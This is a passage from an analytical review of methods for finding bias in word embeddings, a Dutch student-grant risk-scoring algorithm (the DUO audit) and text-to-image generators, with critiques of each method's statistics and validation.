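The rotation test filters out associations that are likely due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones resemble prejudices that people hold. To find out, Swinger and colleagues asked American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, about society's stereotypes rather than the workers' own beliefs.

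### A matching task

Swinger and colleagues chose not to show workers a group of names with its linked words and ask whether this was a stereotype. That would have been the simplest approach, but people can justify almost any pairing once they have seen it. Their example was the colour red, which someone could connect to nearly any group.

For each category, workers matched the significant word triples to groups of names, each represented by five names, without seeing the algorithm's answer. One task had eight triples and eight groups, and four of the groups were mostly female. For the triple "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman", workers most often chose the group represented by Janice, Jeanette, Lenna, Mattie and Marylynn, as the algorithm had. At least 18 workers did each task, and they earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority. An association passed if workers most often chose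 the same group as the algorithm.

In pilot runs, many workers did not know the names well enough to do this, so the researchers added a qualification test. Workers sorted 36 names, three from each group, into the 12 groups. Guessing would get about three right. Only the 37% of workers who got more than half right went on to the main task. Swinger and colleagues reasonably take this pass rate as a sign that the groups meant something to many workers, but the results also come from people unusually good at matching American names to groups.

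Another 13 to 15 ratings per association, on a scale from 1 to 7, measured how offensive the successfully matched associations were.

| Embedding | Significant associations | Workers agreed with the algorithm | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The percentages cover only about a third of the 837 associations. Workers saw only the 12 top-ranked categories from each embedding, which comes to about 290 associations at an average of 8.1 triples per task. The paper also doesn't specify what rating counted as offensive.

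The low figure for GloVe may partly reflect harder tasks for its workers. GloVe averaged about seven significant associations per category, compared with fewer than four for the other two embeddings, so its workers probably had more groups to choose from. Some of its clusters also mixed names from different communities, such as the one with both Yair and Amina, which made it hard to tell from five names what the cluster represented.

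### What the agreement shows

Across the three embeddings, the workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's 65% of the time. Guessing produces one correct match per task on average, however many groups there are, so with 8.1 groups the chance rate is about 12%.

A worker who could only tell women's names from men's could narrow the eight groups in the nurse example to four, which raises the chance of a correct guess to 25%. But 65% is still well above that, which is good evidence that Americans recognise most of the strongest associations.

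An association that workers recognise isn't necessarily a stereotype. Workers can match "shekels" to Yael and Moses just by knowing that these are Israeli names and that Israel's currency is the shekel. The offensiveness ratings help to separate such cases from "illegal immigrant" and "drug trafficking", which workers rated among the most offensive associations.

More seriously, enumeration is meant to find biases that nobody thought to list, but a crowd can only confirm biases it already knows. Suppose an embedding had absorbed a prejudice against a small religious community from one region's newspapers. Most American workers would match the words to some other group, and the study would count the discovery as a failure. The bonus made this worse because a worker who knew the prejudice would earn more by giving the answer others were likely to give.

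If the 5% limit on the false discovery rate held among the 290 associations that workers saw, about 15 of them would be chance results. Workers disagreed with the algorithm on about 100. Unless the rotation test is badly wrong, most of those 100 are real patterns in the embeddings that the workers did not recognise. Many are probably trivial, but any new bias would be among them, and the researchers left them out of the offensiveness ratings.

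### Bias that survives without names

Deleting names from an embedding that links them to jobs may not remove the bias, because other words can reflect the same associations. Swinger and colleagues found that in the Google News embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". The algorithm had linked "hostess" and "volleyball" to a group that is 98% female, and "cab driver" and "cornerback" to one that is 95% male and disproportionately Black. A program that used this embedding to compare applicants with jobs could therefore favour a volleyball player for work as a hostess without seeing a name. The sport would be a proxy, a neutral-looking attribute that stands in for a protected one because the two are correlated.

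To count such cases, the researchers took every combination of two groups, i and i′, and two categories, j and j′, in which both groups had significant associations. They called a combination a potential indirect bias if

$$(\bar{A}_{ij} - \bar{A}_{i'j})\cdot(\bar{A}_{ij'} - \bar{A}_{i'j'}) > 0$$

where Āᵢⱼ is the average vector of the words linked to group i in category j. Multiplying out the brackets gives a simpler reading: the two same-group pairs must be more similar in total than the two mixed pairs. With invented similarities of 0.30 for hostess and volleyball, 0.20 for cab driver and cornerback, 0.10 for hostess and cornerback, and 0.15 for cab driver and volleyball, the comparison is 0.50 against 0.25, so the combination counts.

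In word2vec, 99% of 2,713 combinations met the condition. The figures were 98% of 1,125 for fastText and 97% of 1,796 for GloVe. (The GloVe count looks wrong. However one arranges 442 associations in a grid of 12 groups and 64 categories, they form at least 12,000 such combinations.)

Unrelated directions would meet the condition about half the time. The 99% result is less striking than that comparison suggests, because the algorithm had picked each set of words for lying in the direction of its group's names, which already tilts both brackets the same way, and because any margin above zero counts. Swinger and colleagues also acknowledge that some similarities come from meaning alone, as when "volunteer" is closer to "volunteers" than to "recruits". The result supports their conclusion that removing names is unlikely to remove the bias, but they did not test a system that makes hiring decisions,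 so it does not show that 99% of the combinations would affect anyone's job application.

### Groups that never appeared

Workers could only judge groups that had formed clusters, and some large groups had not. Even when Swinger and colleagues increased the number of clusters, American first names never formed one for any large Asian American group. They suggest that naming practices may be the reason. For example, it would be hard to infer Kevin Nakamura's ancestry from his first name alone.

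Surnames from the US census did produce a largely Asian cluster, including Yu, Tamashiro, Heng, Feng and Nakamura. The algorithm linked it to "noodles", "dumplings" and "soy sauce", as well as "migrant workers" and "maids". But surnames don't indicate gender, so an auditor would have to run both lists and would still miss associations specific to Asian American women. Worse, the table of first names doesn't show that a group is missing.

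Swinger and colleagues are also unsure how far the method can detect bias against non-binary people, whom the birth records do not identify. The output included some terms for transgender people, but the algorithm and the crowd both matched them to clusters of names that represented other groups.

### When the algorithm finds nothing

Despite these gaps, Swinger and colleagues argue that if the method finds no biases in an embedding, "this is evidence for lack of bias", and that engineers could treat such a result as a sign that they can proceed. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method detects biases that are present.

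Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that an embedding has a particular bias, and that the algorithm would flag it 60% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the algorithm doesn't flag the bias, the estimate falls from 80% to about 63%, so the bias is still more likely than not. If the bias concerns a group that never forms a cluster, the algorithm is no more likely to flag it when it exists than when it doesn't, so the estimate stays at 80%.

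Swinger and colleagues tried the idea on an embedding that was supposed to have little gender bias left. Kalai, Tolga Bolukbasi and others had made it in 2016 by modifying the Google News embedding. They computed a gender direction g, of length 1, from ten pairs of gendered words, then removed that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition:

$$\vec{w}\,' = \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

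If g is (1, 0), for example, a word at (0.3, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8). They also adjusted pairs such as "woman" and "man" so that each neutral word was equally close to both.

In this embedding, names still clustered by gender, but the most gendered clusters had many fewer significant associations. The two most male ones had none at all. One of them, with Brian, Ernie, Matthew, Kenny and Wayne, was 95% male. (The embedding as a whole did not get a clean result. A group that was about half Black was still linked to "aggravated robbery", as one would expect when the repair dealt only with gender.)

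Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the same embedding and found that plenty of gender bias remained after the repair. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from before the repair, leaving out inherently gendered words such as "mother". K-means sorted the repaired vectors into two clusters that matched the original division with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the vectors before the repair. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words, and it correctly predicted the original gender bias of 88.88% of 4,000 others.

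They explain that removing one direction leaves most similarities between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to treat all these words alike, and so reproduce the bias without using an explicitly gendered word.

The most direct evidence that the lack of flagged associations for men's names was misleading comes from the WEAT. With men's names such as John and Mike and women's names such as Amy and Lisa, the associations with career and family and with mathematics and the arts were still highly significant. The result for science and the arts was much weaker, and its p-value of 0.0467 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, but the other two results are sufficient evidence on their own.

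The difference in method probably explains the conflict. Unlike the WEAT, the enumeration algorithm never compares men's names directly with women's. It also keeps only three words per category and corrects for hundreds of tests, so it can easily miss a moderate bias spread over many words. Tests based on a short expert list are better at finding the biases on that list.

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reviews several later repairs that go further. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes another, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. This removes more than one direction, but only information that a linear classifier can use, and the classifier in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment was not linear.

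In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) is more cautious about negative results. Using a different method, he found that embeddings represented Black women as less feminine than white women and less Black than Black men. He warns that his method can "only provide positive evidence", so failing to detect bias is no evidence that a system is free of it. A negative result from a sensitive test is some evidence that bias is absent, but nobody has measured how sensitive the enumeration algorithm is, so Lepori's rule is safer for now.

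### Fixing the groups and searching for the words

People can avoid the problem of missing clusters by naming the groups themselves and using the algorithm only to find the words associated with them. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) did this for gender in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*. They clustered word vectors to find new categories of biased words and tested these categories with the WEAT. Intersectional groups are harder, because some stereotypes about Black women are not stereotypes about women or Black people in general.

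Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, call these "emergent" biases. Their example is the association between African American women and "hair weaves". They used names to represent six groups in the GloVe embedding: African American, European American and Mexican American women and men. For each pair of groups, they calculated the WEAT's word score with the two groups' names as the two sets, then divided that score by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all those names.

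To find intersectional biases, the method compares the target group with each of the others and keeps every word that scores above a threshold in at least one comparison. To find emergent biases, it takes those words and compares women with men and one race with another. It then drops any word that scores above the threshold there too. With a threshold of 0.5 and invented scores, it works like this for African American women:

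| Word | Highest score against another group | Women against men | African American against European American | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assertive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | emergent |
| athletic | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | intersectional only |
| punctual | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | not detected |

The right answers came from a study in which the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau asked students to write down stereotypes of various groups in their own words. This is a better standard than the matching task in one respect, because no algorithm's output could influence what the students wrote. Guo and Caliskan combined the students' words for the six groups with unrelated words from the WEAT to make a 98-word test set.

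They report accuracies of 81.6% and 82.7% for intersectional biases about African American and Mexican American women, and 84.7% and 65.3% for emergent ones. They compare these with rates of "random correct identification" between 6.1% and 14.3%. This comparison is wrong because those rates are the share of the 98 words that belong on each list, whereas accuracy also counts every word correctly left off. A method that flagged no words would have higher accuracy than theirs on all four tasks.

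| Task | Words that belong on the list | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing | Highest possible share of flagged words that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American women, intersectional | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% | 44% |
| Mexican American women, intersectional | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% | 43% |
| African American women, emergent | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 38% |
| Mexican American women, emergent | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% | 15% |

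The last column follows from the reported accuracies. In the bottom row, 65.3% accuracy over 98 decisions means 64 were correct and 34 were wrong. In the best case, the method found all six words and wrongly flagged 34 others, so 6 of its 40 flags were correct.

Guo and Caliskan deliberately accepted some false alarms to find more of the real associations. Their method may well be better than chance at ranking words, but most of the words it flagged were not on the students' lists. They also set the thresholds using the same 98 words they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the results.

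Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that they have not validated the method on a whole vocabulary. GloVe has more than two million words, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 100,000 false associations. So far, they have shown only that the method can partly recover a list that people had already written.

Associations found in one system may also not hold in another. Guo and Caliskan measured the emergent stereotypes about Mexican American women in several language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, averaging across 10,000 samples of sentences from Reddit. The effect size was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2, where the association was slightly reversed.

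### Biased concepts on Reddit

In *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) used fixed groups to study the people who wrote the text. Online communities invent their own vocabulary, so an outsider can't easily list the words to test. The researchers trained one embedding on 2.8 million comments from r/TheRedPill, a Reddit forum whose members believe that society disadvantages men, and another on 8.7 million comments from r/Atheism. People supplied only the words that defined each pair of groups, which were women and men for the first forum and Islam and Christianity for the second.

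The method scores each word by how much closer it is to one group than to the other, then multiplies this by a measure of how common the word is. In r/TheRedPill's vocabulary of 59,712 words, the 1,000th most common word scores about 0.49 with half the maximum bias, while the 50,000th scores only 0.16 even with the maximum bias. This keeps rare, unstable words out of the results, but it also discards any vicious term that only a few members use.

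The method keeps words that score more than four standard deviations above the average, clusters them by meaning and labels each cluster using an existing dictionary of topics. In r/TheRedPill, 26.3% of the clusters linked to women concerned relationships, particularly sexual ones, and 12.3% concerned clothes and appearance. Of those linked to men, 15.8% concerned power and 10.5% warfare. The words included local slang such as "plate", a person someone uses for sex, which a general list of gender stereotypes would probably not contain. In r/Atheism, 20.8% of the clusters linked to Islam concerned warfare, while nearly half of those linked to Christianity concerned religion.

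Ferrer-Aran and colleagues checked stability by retraining each embedding four times on a random half of the comments. For r/TheRedPill, the main topics overlapped with the originals by an average of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2019 study lacked this useful check, although topics are broad and can stay the same while the individual words change.

In the Google News embedding, where earlier studies had tested for specific gender biases, the method found twice as many career clusters for men as for women, and three times as many family clusters for women as for men. Science and mathematics barely appeared, with three clusters and one for men. The method also found links between women and physical appearance, a familiar stereotype that the standard tests had missed. These links were stronger than any of the biases earlier researchers had tested in that embedding.

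Their significance tests add little to this, however, because they are circular, a problem that the random rotations in the 2019 algorithm were designed to avoid. The method selects words because they are biased, then uses the WEAT to test whether clusters of those words are biased. In the Google News embedding, every comparison was significant, even after a correction for multiple tests.

People still have to interpret the clusters. One cluster in r/TheRedPill, labelled "casual", had a positive sentiment score, but its words came from discussions about sleeping with as many women as possible. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) reports that the words that occur unusually often with a racial or ethnic group revealed little about stereotypes, so its method also scores how favourably the text portrays the group.

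### Letting a person steer the search

*WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a visual tool, intended for people who may not program, that leaves more of the search to the user. It shows up to 50,000 words from an embedding, each as a line crossing several axes, which by default represent gender, race, religion, age and wealth. A user who selects the "male" and "Islam" ends of two axes sees the words that are strongly associated with both. Users can also add an axis by typing in words for its two ends, and they decide which associations are objectionable.

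In the Google News embedding, the words for Black Muslim men included "gun", "assassination" and "thugs", while those for white Christian women included "romantic", "nuns" and "virgin". These are recognisable stereotypes, but the tool does not test whether a list is longer or more coherent than chance would produce. For its published examples, a word had to be in the top quarter of the words leaning towards each of the group's attributes. If half of all words lean each way, one word in eight passes for each attribute, so about 98 of the 50,000 words would qualify for any combination of three attributes even if the scores were random and independent. A user could easily pick the 20 most striking of these and see a pattern.

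Each axis also has only two ends, so the tool places the word "Asian" on the white side of an axis running from Black to white. Ghai and colleagues interviewed five university researchers, who found the tool useful and mostly easy to understand but wanted more than two groups per axis. The interviews covered usability, and nobody measured how many of the associations were real.

WordBias also cannot find emergent biases, because it requires a word to be associated with each part of the group separately, so it would miss "hair weaves". In a later version of the paper, Ghai and colleagues cite the psychologists' study of 627 students, in which 88% of the stereotypes about white women overlapped with those about white people or women in general, compared with only 44% of the equivalent stereotypes about Black women. A tool that looks for overlap would therefore miss more than half of the stereotypes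 about Black women.

Guo and Caliskan's method can in principle find the rest, but it also produces many false alarms. Researchers still have no agreed way to decide which approach is better. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) notes that there is no standard measure of intersectional bias in embeddings of this kind.

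## Finding unequally treated groups without demographic data: the Dutch student grant audit

An audit of automated decisions usually starts from a file of records rather than a word embedding, with one row per person and a column for the decision. To enumerate biases in such a file, an algorithm can cluster the people, much as Swinger and colleagues clustered names, and report any cluster that the system treats unusually badly. The auditor doesn't need a list of groups or information about anyone's ethnicity.

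*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a formula that scored Dutch students for suspected misuse of grants. The government had already admitted that the checks were discriminatory, and official statistics showed which students had been at a disadvantage, so the researchers could check whether their clusters matched those groups.

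### A risk score from three attributes

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, by some €200 a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education, known as DUO, used this formula to help decide whom to check:

$$\text{risk score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3)$$

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table of the student's age and distance from their parents' address. It ranges from 5 to 120 and is higher for younger students and those who live nearby. R₃ adds up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending on their ages in official records and how long they have lived away from home. DUO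 treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

For example, R₂ is 65 for a 19-year-old who lives 7 km from her parents. In lower vocational education she scores 1.2 × 65 = 78, which is high risk, but at university she scores 0.8 × 65 = 52, which is not. If she lives 30 km away, R₂ falls to 25 and she is not high risk in any type of education.

The formula uses no machine learning and does not include migration background, but distance was partly a proxy for it. Figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, indicated that students with a migration background tended to live closer to home, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted*. Type of education was another proxy, since students with a non-European background were more likely to be in vocational education.

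European law calls this indirect discrimination, meaning that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Holstege and colleagues compare it with a Spanish case about pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

### The apology and the repayments

In 2023, three news organisations reported that DUO's inspectors had mainly targeted students with a migration background (Erasmus Magazine, *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*). The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, switched off the algorithm and moved to random checks, which he called "undoubtedly less effective" (Erasmus Magazine, *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*). In March 2024, the accounting firm PwC concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated, and the government apologised.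 By then the algorithm had scored more than 350,000 students.

In November 2024, the government decided to repay everyone DUO had penalised under the old system. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* put the cost at €61 million for just over 10,000 students, or about €6,000 per student on average.

The repayments have been slow. DUO finished analysing the roughly 10,000 files in the summer of 2025, and its *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026) was still reporting on the progress of the reversals a year later. DUO is also still developing a new way to check students. The government plans to pay €2,000 in damages to students whom DUO had fined, according to the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (April 2026). Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that in June 2026 a state commission on discrimination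 and racism cited DUO when it advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether.

### Why auditors often lack data on ethnicity

The obvious way to test the formula is to compare the scores of students with and without a migration background. When the government apologised, nobody had hard figures for this comparison. Investigators had relied on last names and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

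Data protection law is a large part of the reason that auditors lack demographic data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. This protects people from discrimination but also makes discrimination harder to detect. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) reports that some academics think an employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring algorithm discriminates on that basis.

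The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias detection, but only for the providers, or developers, of high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems. The regulation's preamble gives the example of biased risk-scoring tools that keep some groups from getting public permits or licences.

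The new exception is still narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must protect the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why no other data would do. It must also not give other parties access to the data, which appears to rule out using an outside auditor who would need them. Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for bias, and it probably would not cover DUO's formula, because it applies to AI systems and the AI Act's preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. A separate proposal to change EU data law more broadly was still pending in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

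DUO got around this problem by asking Statistics Netherlands to count how many grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The agency released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that advises on the use of algorithms, used these totals in its first audit of DUO.

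This is a good solution where a national statistics office has the right records, but someone has to ask it about a particular group. An auditor who doesn't suspect a problem with migration background has no reason to request those totals. Algorithm Audit's clustering tool is meant for auditors who have no such suspicion, or who have one but can't get the data. It is available as free software and as a web application for people who don't program.

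### Splitting the students into clusters

The tool uses hierarchical bias-aware clustering, a method that Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published in 2021 for finding users whom recommendation systems served badly. The auditor first chooses a bias metric, a number describing how the system treated each person. In the DUO audit, the metric was 1 for students the formula rated high risk and 0 for all others.

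Everyone starts in one cluster. In each round, the algorithm takes the untried cluster in which the metric has the highest standard deviation and splits it into two groups of people with similar attributes. It keeps the split if both new clusters exceed a minimum size. It stops when it has tried every cluster or reached a set number of rounds.

For a metric that is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with a 1. It is highest when p is one half. A cluster in which two thirds of the students are high risk has a standard deviation of 0.47, and one in which a tenth are high risk has a standard deviation of 0.30, so the algorithm splits the first. This split makes sense because a cluster with mixed outcomes may contain two groups that the system treats differently.

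Suppose the first cluster contains just six students. They are invented, but their scores come from DUO's actual table, with R₃ set to zero.

| Student | Education | Age | Distance to parents | Score | High risk | Differences from centre 1 | Differences from centre 2 | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | upper vocational | 19–20 | 1–2 km | 94 | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | upper vocational | 21–22 | 2–5 km | 72 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
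| C | higher professional | 19–20 | 2–5 km | 75 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | higher professional | 21–22 | 2–5 km | 65 | yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | university | 21–22 | 20–50 km | 16 | no | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| F | higher professional | 23–24 | 20–50 km | 15 | no | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Since the attributes are categories, the algorithm uses k-modes, a version of k-means that measures distance by counting how many attributes differ. Say that centre 1 is an upper vocational student aged 19–20 who lives 2–5 km away, and centre 2 is a higher professional student aged 21–22 who lives 20–50 km away. Each student joins the cluster whose centre differs from them on fewer attributes. The algorithm then updates each centre to the most common values in its cluster. Here that changes neither centre, so the split is final. The share of high-risk students was 67% before the split, and is now 100% in cluster 1 and 33% in cluster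 2.

Student D is high risk but ends up in the low-risk cluster because the algorithm uses the bias metric only to choose which cluster to split, and uses the attributes to decide where to split it. Each cluster therefore contains people with similar attributes, and the clusters are then found to differ in outcomes. Another split might separate high and low risk more sharply, but the algorithm does not try it.

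To keep a split, the published procedure also requires at least one new cluster to have an average metric no lower than the old cluster's. Every split meets this requirement, because the old average is a weighted average of the two new ones and so cannot be higher than both.

The minimum cluster size matters much more. For the main DUO dataset, Holstege and colleagues considered 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students, and chose among them using a statistical index of how well the clusters separated. Even with a minimum of 5,000, a group smaller than about 3% of the students used for clustering could not get its own cluster. A small minority could therefore be rated high risk every time and still be absorbed into a larger cluster with an ordinary average.

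### Guarding against false alarms

Like Swinger and colleagues' algorithm, this one will find differences even in random data. Its 2021 version had no detailed procedure for deciding which differences to believe, so Holstege and colleagues added several.

The most important safeguard against chance findings is sample splitting. The researchers formed the clusters using 80% of the students, assigned each of the remaining 20% to the nearest cluster centre, and tested for differences only among that 20%. A cluster that stands out by luck in the first group should look ordinary in the second. They also applied the Bonferroni correction because they tested each cluster separately.

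The paper's main text describes using a bootstrapped null distribution to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. A computer repeatedly resamples the data as though the cluster and everyone else had the same average, and records the size of the gap each time. But the paper's own results don't rely on this method. For DUO, the researchers used Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard formula for comparing proportions.

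To check these safeguards, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 artificial people in five groups. In one scenario, all five groups had the same average bias, so any alarm was false. The gaps between clusters were substantial in the data used to form the clusters but disappeared in fresh data. The tests still raised false alarms far more than 5% of the time without the Bonferroni correction, but no more than 5% of the time with it.

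In the other scenario, bias did rise from one group to the next. The safeguards made the method somewhat less likely to detect this, as such safeguards usually do. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data were simple, with only two attributes per person.

In another simulation, more relevant to DUO, the researchers trained a model to predict an outcome unrelated to people's attributes, then used the model's predictions as the bias metric. The ordinary test often showed significant differences between clusters, because the model's predictions depended on the attributes even though the outcome didn't. A permutation test that shuffled the outcomes corrected the problem.

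The null hypothesis is that clusters of students with different education, ages and distances have the same rate of high-risk ratings. But DUO's formula assigns the ratings using education, age and distance, so the rates are likely to differ. Sample splitting can't remove these differences, because the formula treats both parts of the sample alike. As expected, all three clusters in the main analysis differed significantly from the other students, with p-values below 0.00001.

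### What the clusters contained

The main analysis used students from 2014, the last year when all types of students could receive the grant. The researchers left out 34,050 students whose risk the formula classed as unknown, for example because their distance was missing. Clustering the remaining 214,599 produced three groups.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
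| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Education | all university | mostly higher professional | more often vocational |
| Typical age | more often 19–20 | no clear pattern | more often 15–18 or 25–50 |
| Distance to parents | far | slightly more often 20–50 km | close |

The researchers added the third row after the clustering, which didn't use any data on migration background. Even so, the cluster with the most high-risk ratings also has the largest share of students with a non-European background. The data from 2019, when most recipients were vocational students, gave a similar result with two clusters. In one, 46% of students were high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 14% in the other.

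The estimates of these shares should be close to exact, although Holstege and colleagues list the need for them as a limitation. Four types of education, five age groups and eight distances make 160 combinations, each of which falls entirely within one cluster. Adding up the official totals for a cluster's combinations therefore gives the number for that cluster, apart from rounding and the small groups that Statistics Netherlands withheld.

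Cluster 3 corresponds only loosely to students with a non-European background. About 59% of its members had a Dutch or European background. Judging by the figures in the table, it contained only about 35% of all students with a non-European background, and about 41% of those rated high risk. An auditor who used cluster 3 to identify this group would misclassify most of the cluster's members and miss most of the group.

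The table also can't show what matters most, how much more often the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk than other students. If background made no difference within each cluster, the table would imply rates of about 28% for them and 18% for everyone else. But background may well make a difference, because students within a cluster still vary in education, age and distance. The official totals are a better source for this comparison, and an auditor who has them doesn't need the clusters to make it.

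### How much the clusters added to the rule

The main weakness of the DUO case as a test is that the clustering used the same three attributes as the formula. It merged the 160 combinations in DUO's own scoring table into three groups. An auditor with that table could list the combinations that score 60 or more and count the students in each, which would be more accurate than an average over 35,042 students.

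The clusters singled out vocational students without any outside data. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that these students, along with students from racialised groups, were more likely to be flagged. But DUO had written the vocational students' disadvantage into the formula by setting R₁ at 1.2 for some of them and 0.8 for university students.

The connection to migration background came entirely from Statistics Netherlands' figures. Without them, the audit would have shown only that the formula gives high scores to vocational students who live near their parents. An expert on Dutch society might have seen at once that these students were more likely to have a migration background, but an auditor from abroad probably wouldn't have.

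The clusters show which attributes go together, but not which of them caused the unequal treatment, and age is easy to misread in this way. Holstege and colleagues report that students aged 23 or over were more likely to have a non-European background, and note that this fits the older students in cluster 3. But R₂ gives higher scores to younger students, so that part of the formula probably reduced the disparity on average. R₃ has the opposite effect for some older students.

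There is still a reasonable case for the tool. DUO used the formula for more than ten years, and the problem stayed unnoticed for most of that time even though the scoring table was there to read. A summary showing that half of one group was high risk, compared with 3% of another, might have led someone to ask who was in the first group. The tool would be more useful if the system were a machine-learning model with hundreds of attributes and no scoring table, or if the auditor clustered people on attributes that the system didn't use.

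The DUO study doesn't test either of those uses. The researchers already knew about the discrimination, and four of the seven work at Algorithm Audit, which had built the tool and carried out the first audit. A harder test would give the clusters to experts who didn't know the case and record whether any thought to check migration background.

People also made most of the decisions that shaped the result. They chose the bias metric, the attributes, the age and distance bands and the range of minimum cluster sizes, and they decided to compare the clusters with data on migration background instead of, say, disability. The metric covers only the risk rating, so the analysis did not measure any bias in how DUO's staff used the ratings to choose whom to investigate, in the home visits or in the penalties.

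Holstege and colleagues write that the tool "alone cannot establish prohibited discrimination" and offer its clusters as a starting point for deliberation by human experts. Those experts would have to consider whether the unequal ratings were justified, because EU law allows a rule with unequal effects if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. To judge that, they would need to know whether the students rated high risk misused the grant more often. DUO had outcomes for only 3,179 students whom its staff had reviewed, about 1% of the students in the two years of data. The risk ratings had influenced who got reviewed, so those outcomes don't reliably show how common misuse was among the other students. The random checks that DUO began in 2023 could provide a fairer comparison, because they select students regardless of their risk score.

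## Letting a language model propose the biases to test in image generators

Clustering needs a table of data, such as the names in a word embedding or the students in a government file. An image generator makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt, and provides no such table. An auditor who enters "a photo of a doctor" gets a set of pictures and has to decide what to look for in them.

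In 2023 and 2024, two research teams used a language model, called a proposer model, to suggest which biases to test in image generators. Other researchers have since done the same for hiring and lending decisions. Swinger and colleagues' algorithm took its candidate biases from the system it was testing, whereas a proposer model draws on its own training text. That text contains a great deal about doctors and about prejudice, so the model can suggest checking images of doctors for gender or age bias before anyone has generated one. A further step then has to establish whether the generator actually has the bias.

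### Comparing a prompt with rewritten versions

In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) argued that no fixed list of biases suits every prompt, and that averaging over many prompts can hide a bias. For each prompt, their method uses GPT-3.5 to list "bias axes" that might matter, such as gender or physical appearance. GPT-3.5 then writes counterfactual prompts that vary the original along each axis, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor".

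The generator draws 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual. A visual question-answering model, which answers written questions about a picture, describes the images, and the program counts how often each concept occurs in each set. The Concept Association Score (CAS) measures how similar two sets are:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_c \min(w_c, w'_c)}{\sum_c \max(w_c, w'_c)}$$

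Here, w is how often concept c occurs in the original set and w′ is how often it occurs in the counterfactual set. Suppose the original doctor images yield "man" 40 times, "woman" 8 times and "stethoscope" 30 times. If the images of male doctors yield "man" 48 times and "stethoscope" 30 times, the score is (40 + 0 + 30) / (48 + 8 + 30), or 0.81. If the images of female doctors yield "woman" 48 times and "stethoscope" 30 times, the score is (0 + 8 + 30) / (40 + 48 + 30), or 0.32.

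An unbiased set of images should resemble every counterfactual set equally, so TIBET measures bias by how much the scores vary. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is their average distance from their own mean:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{CAS}_i - \overline{\text{CAS}}\right|$$

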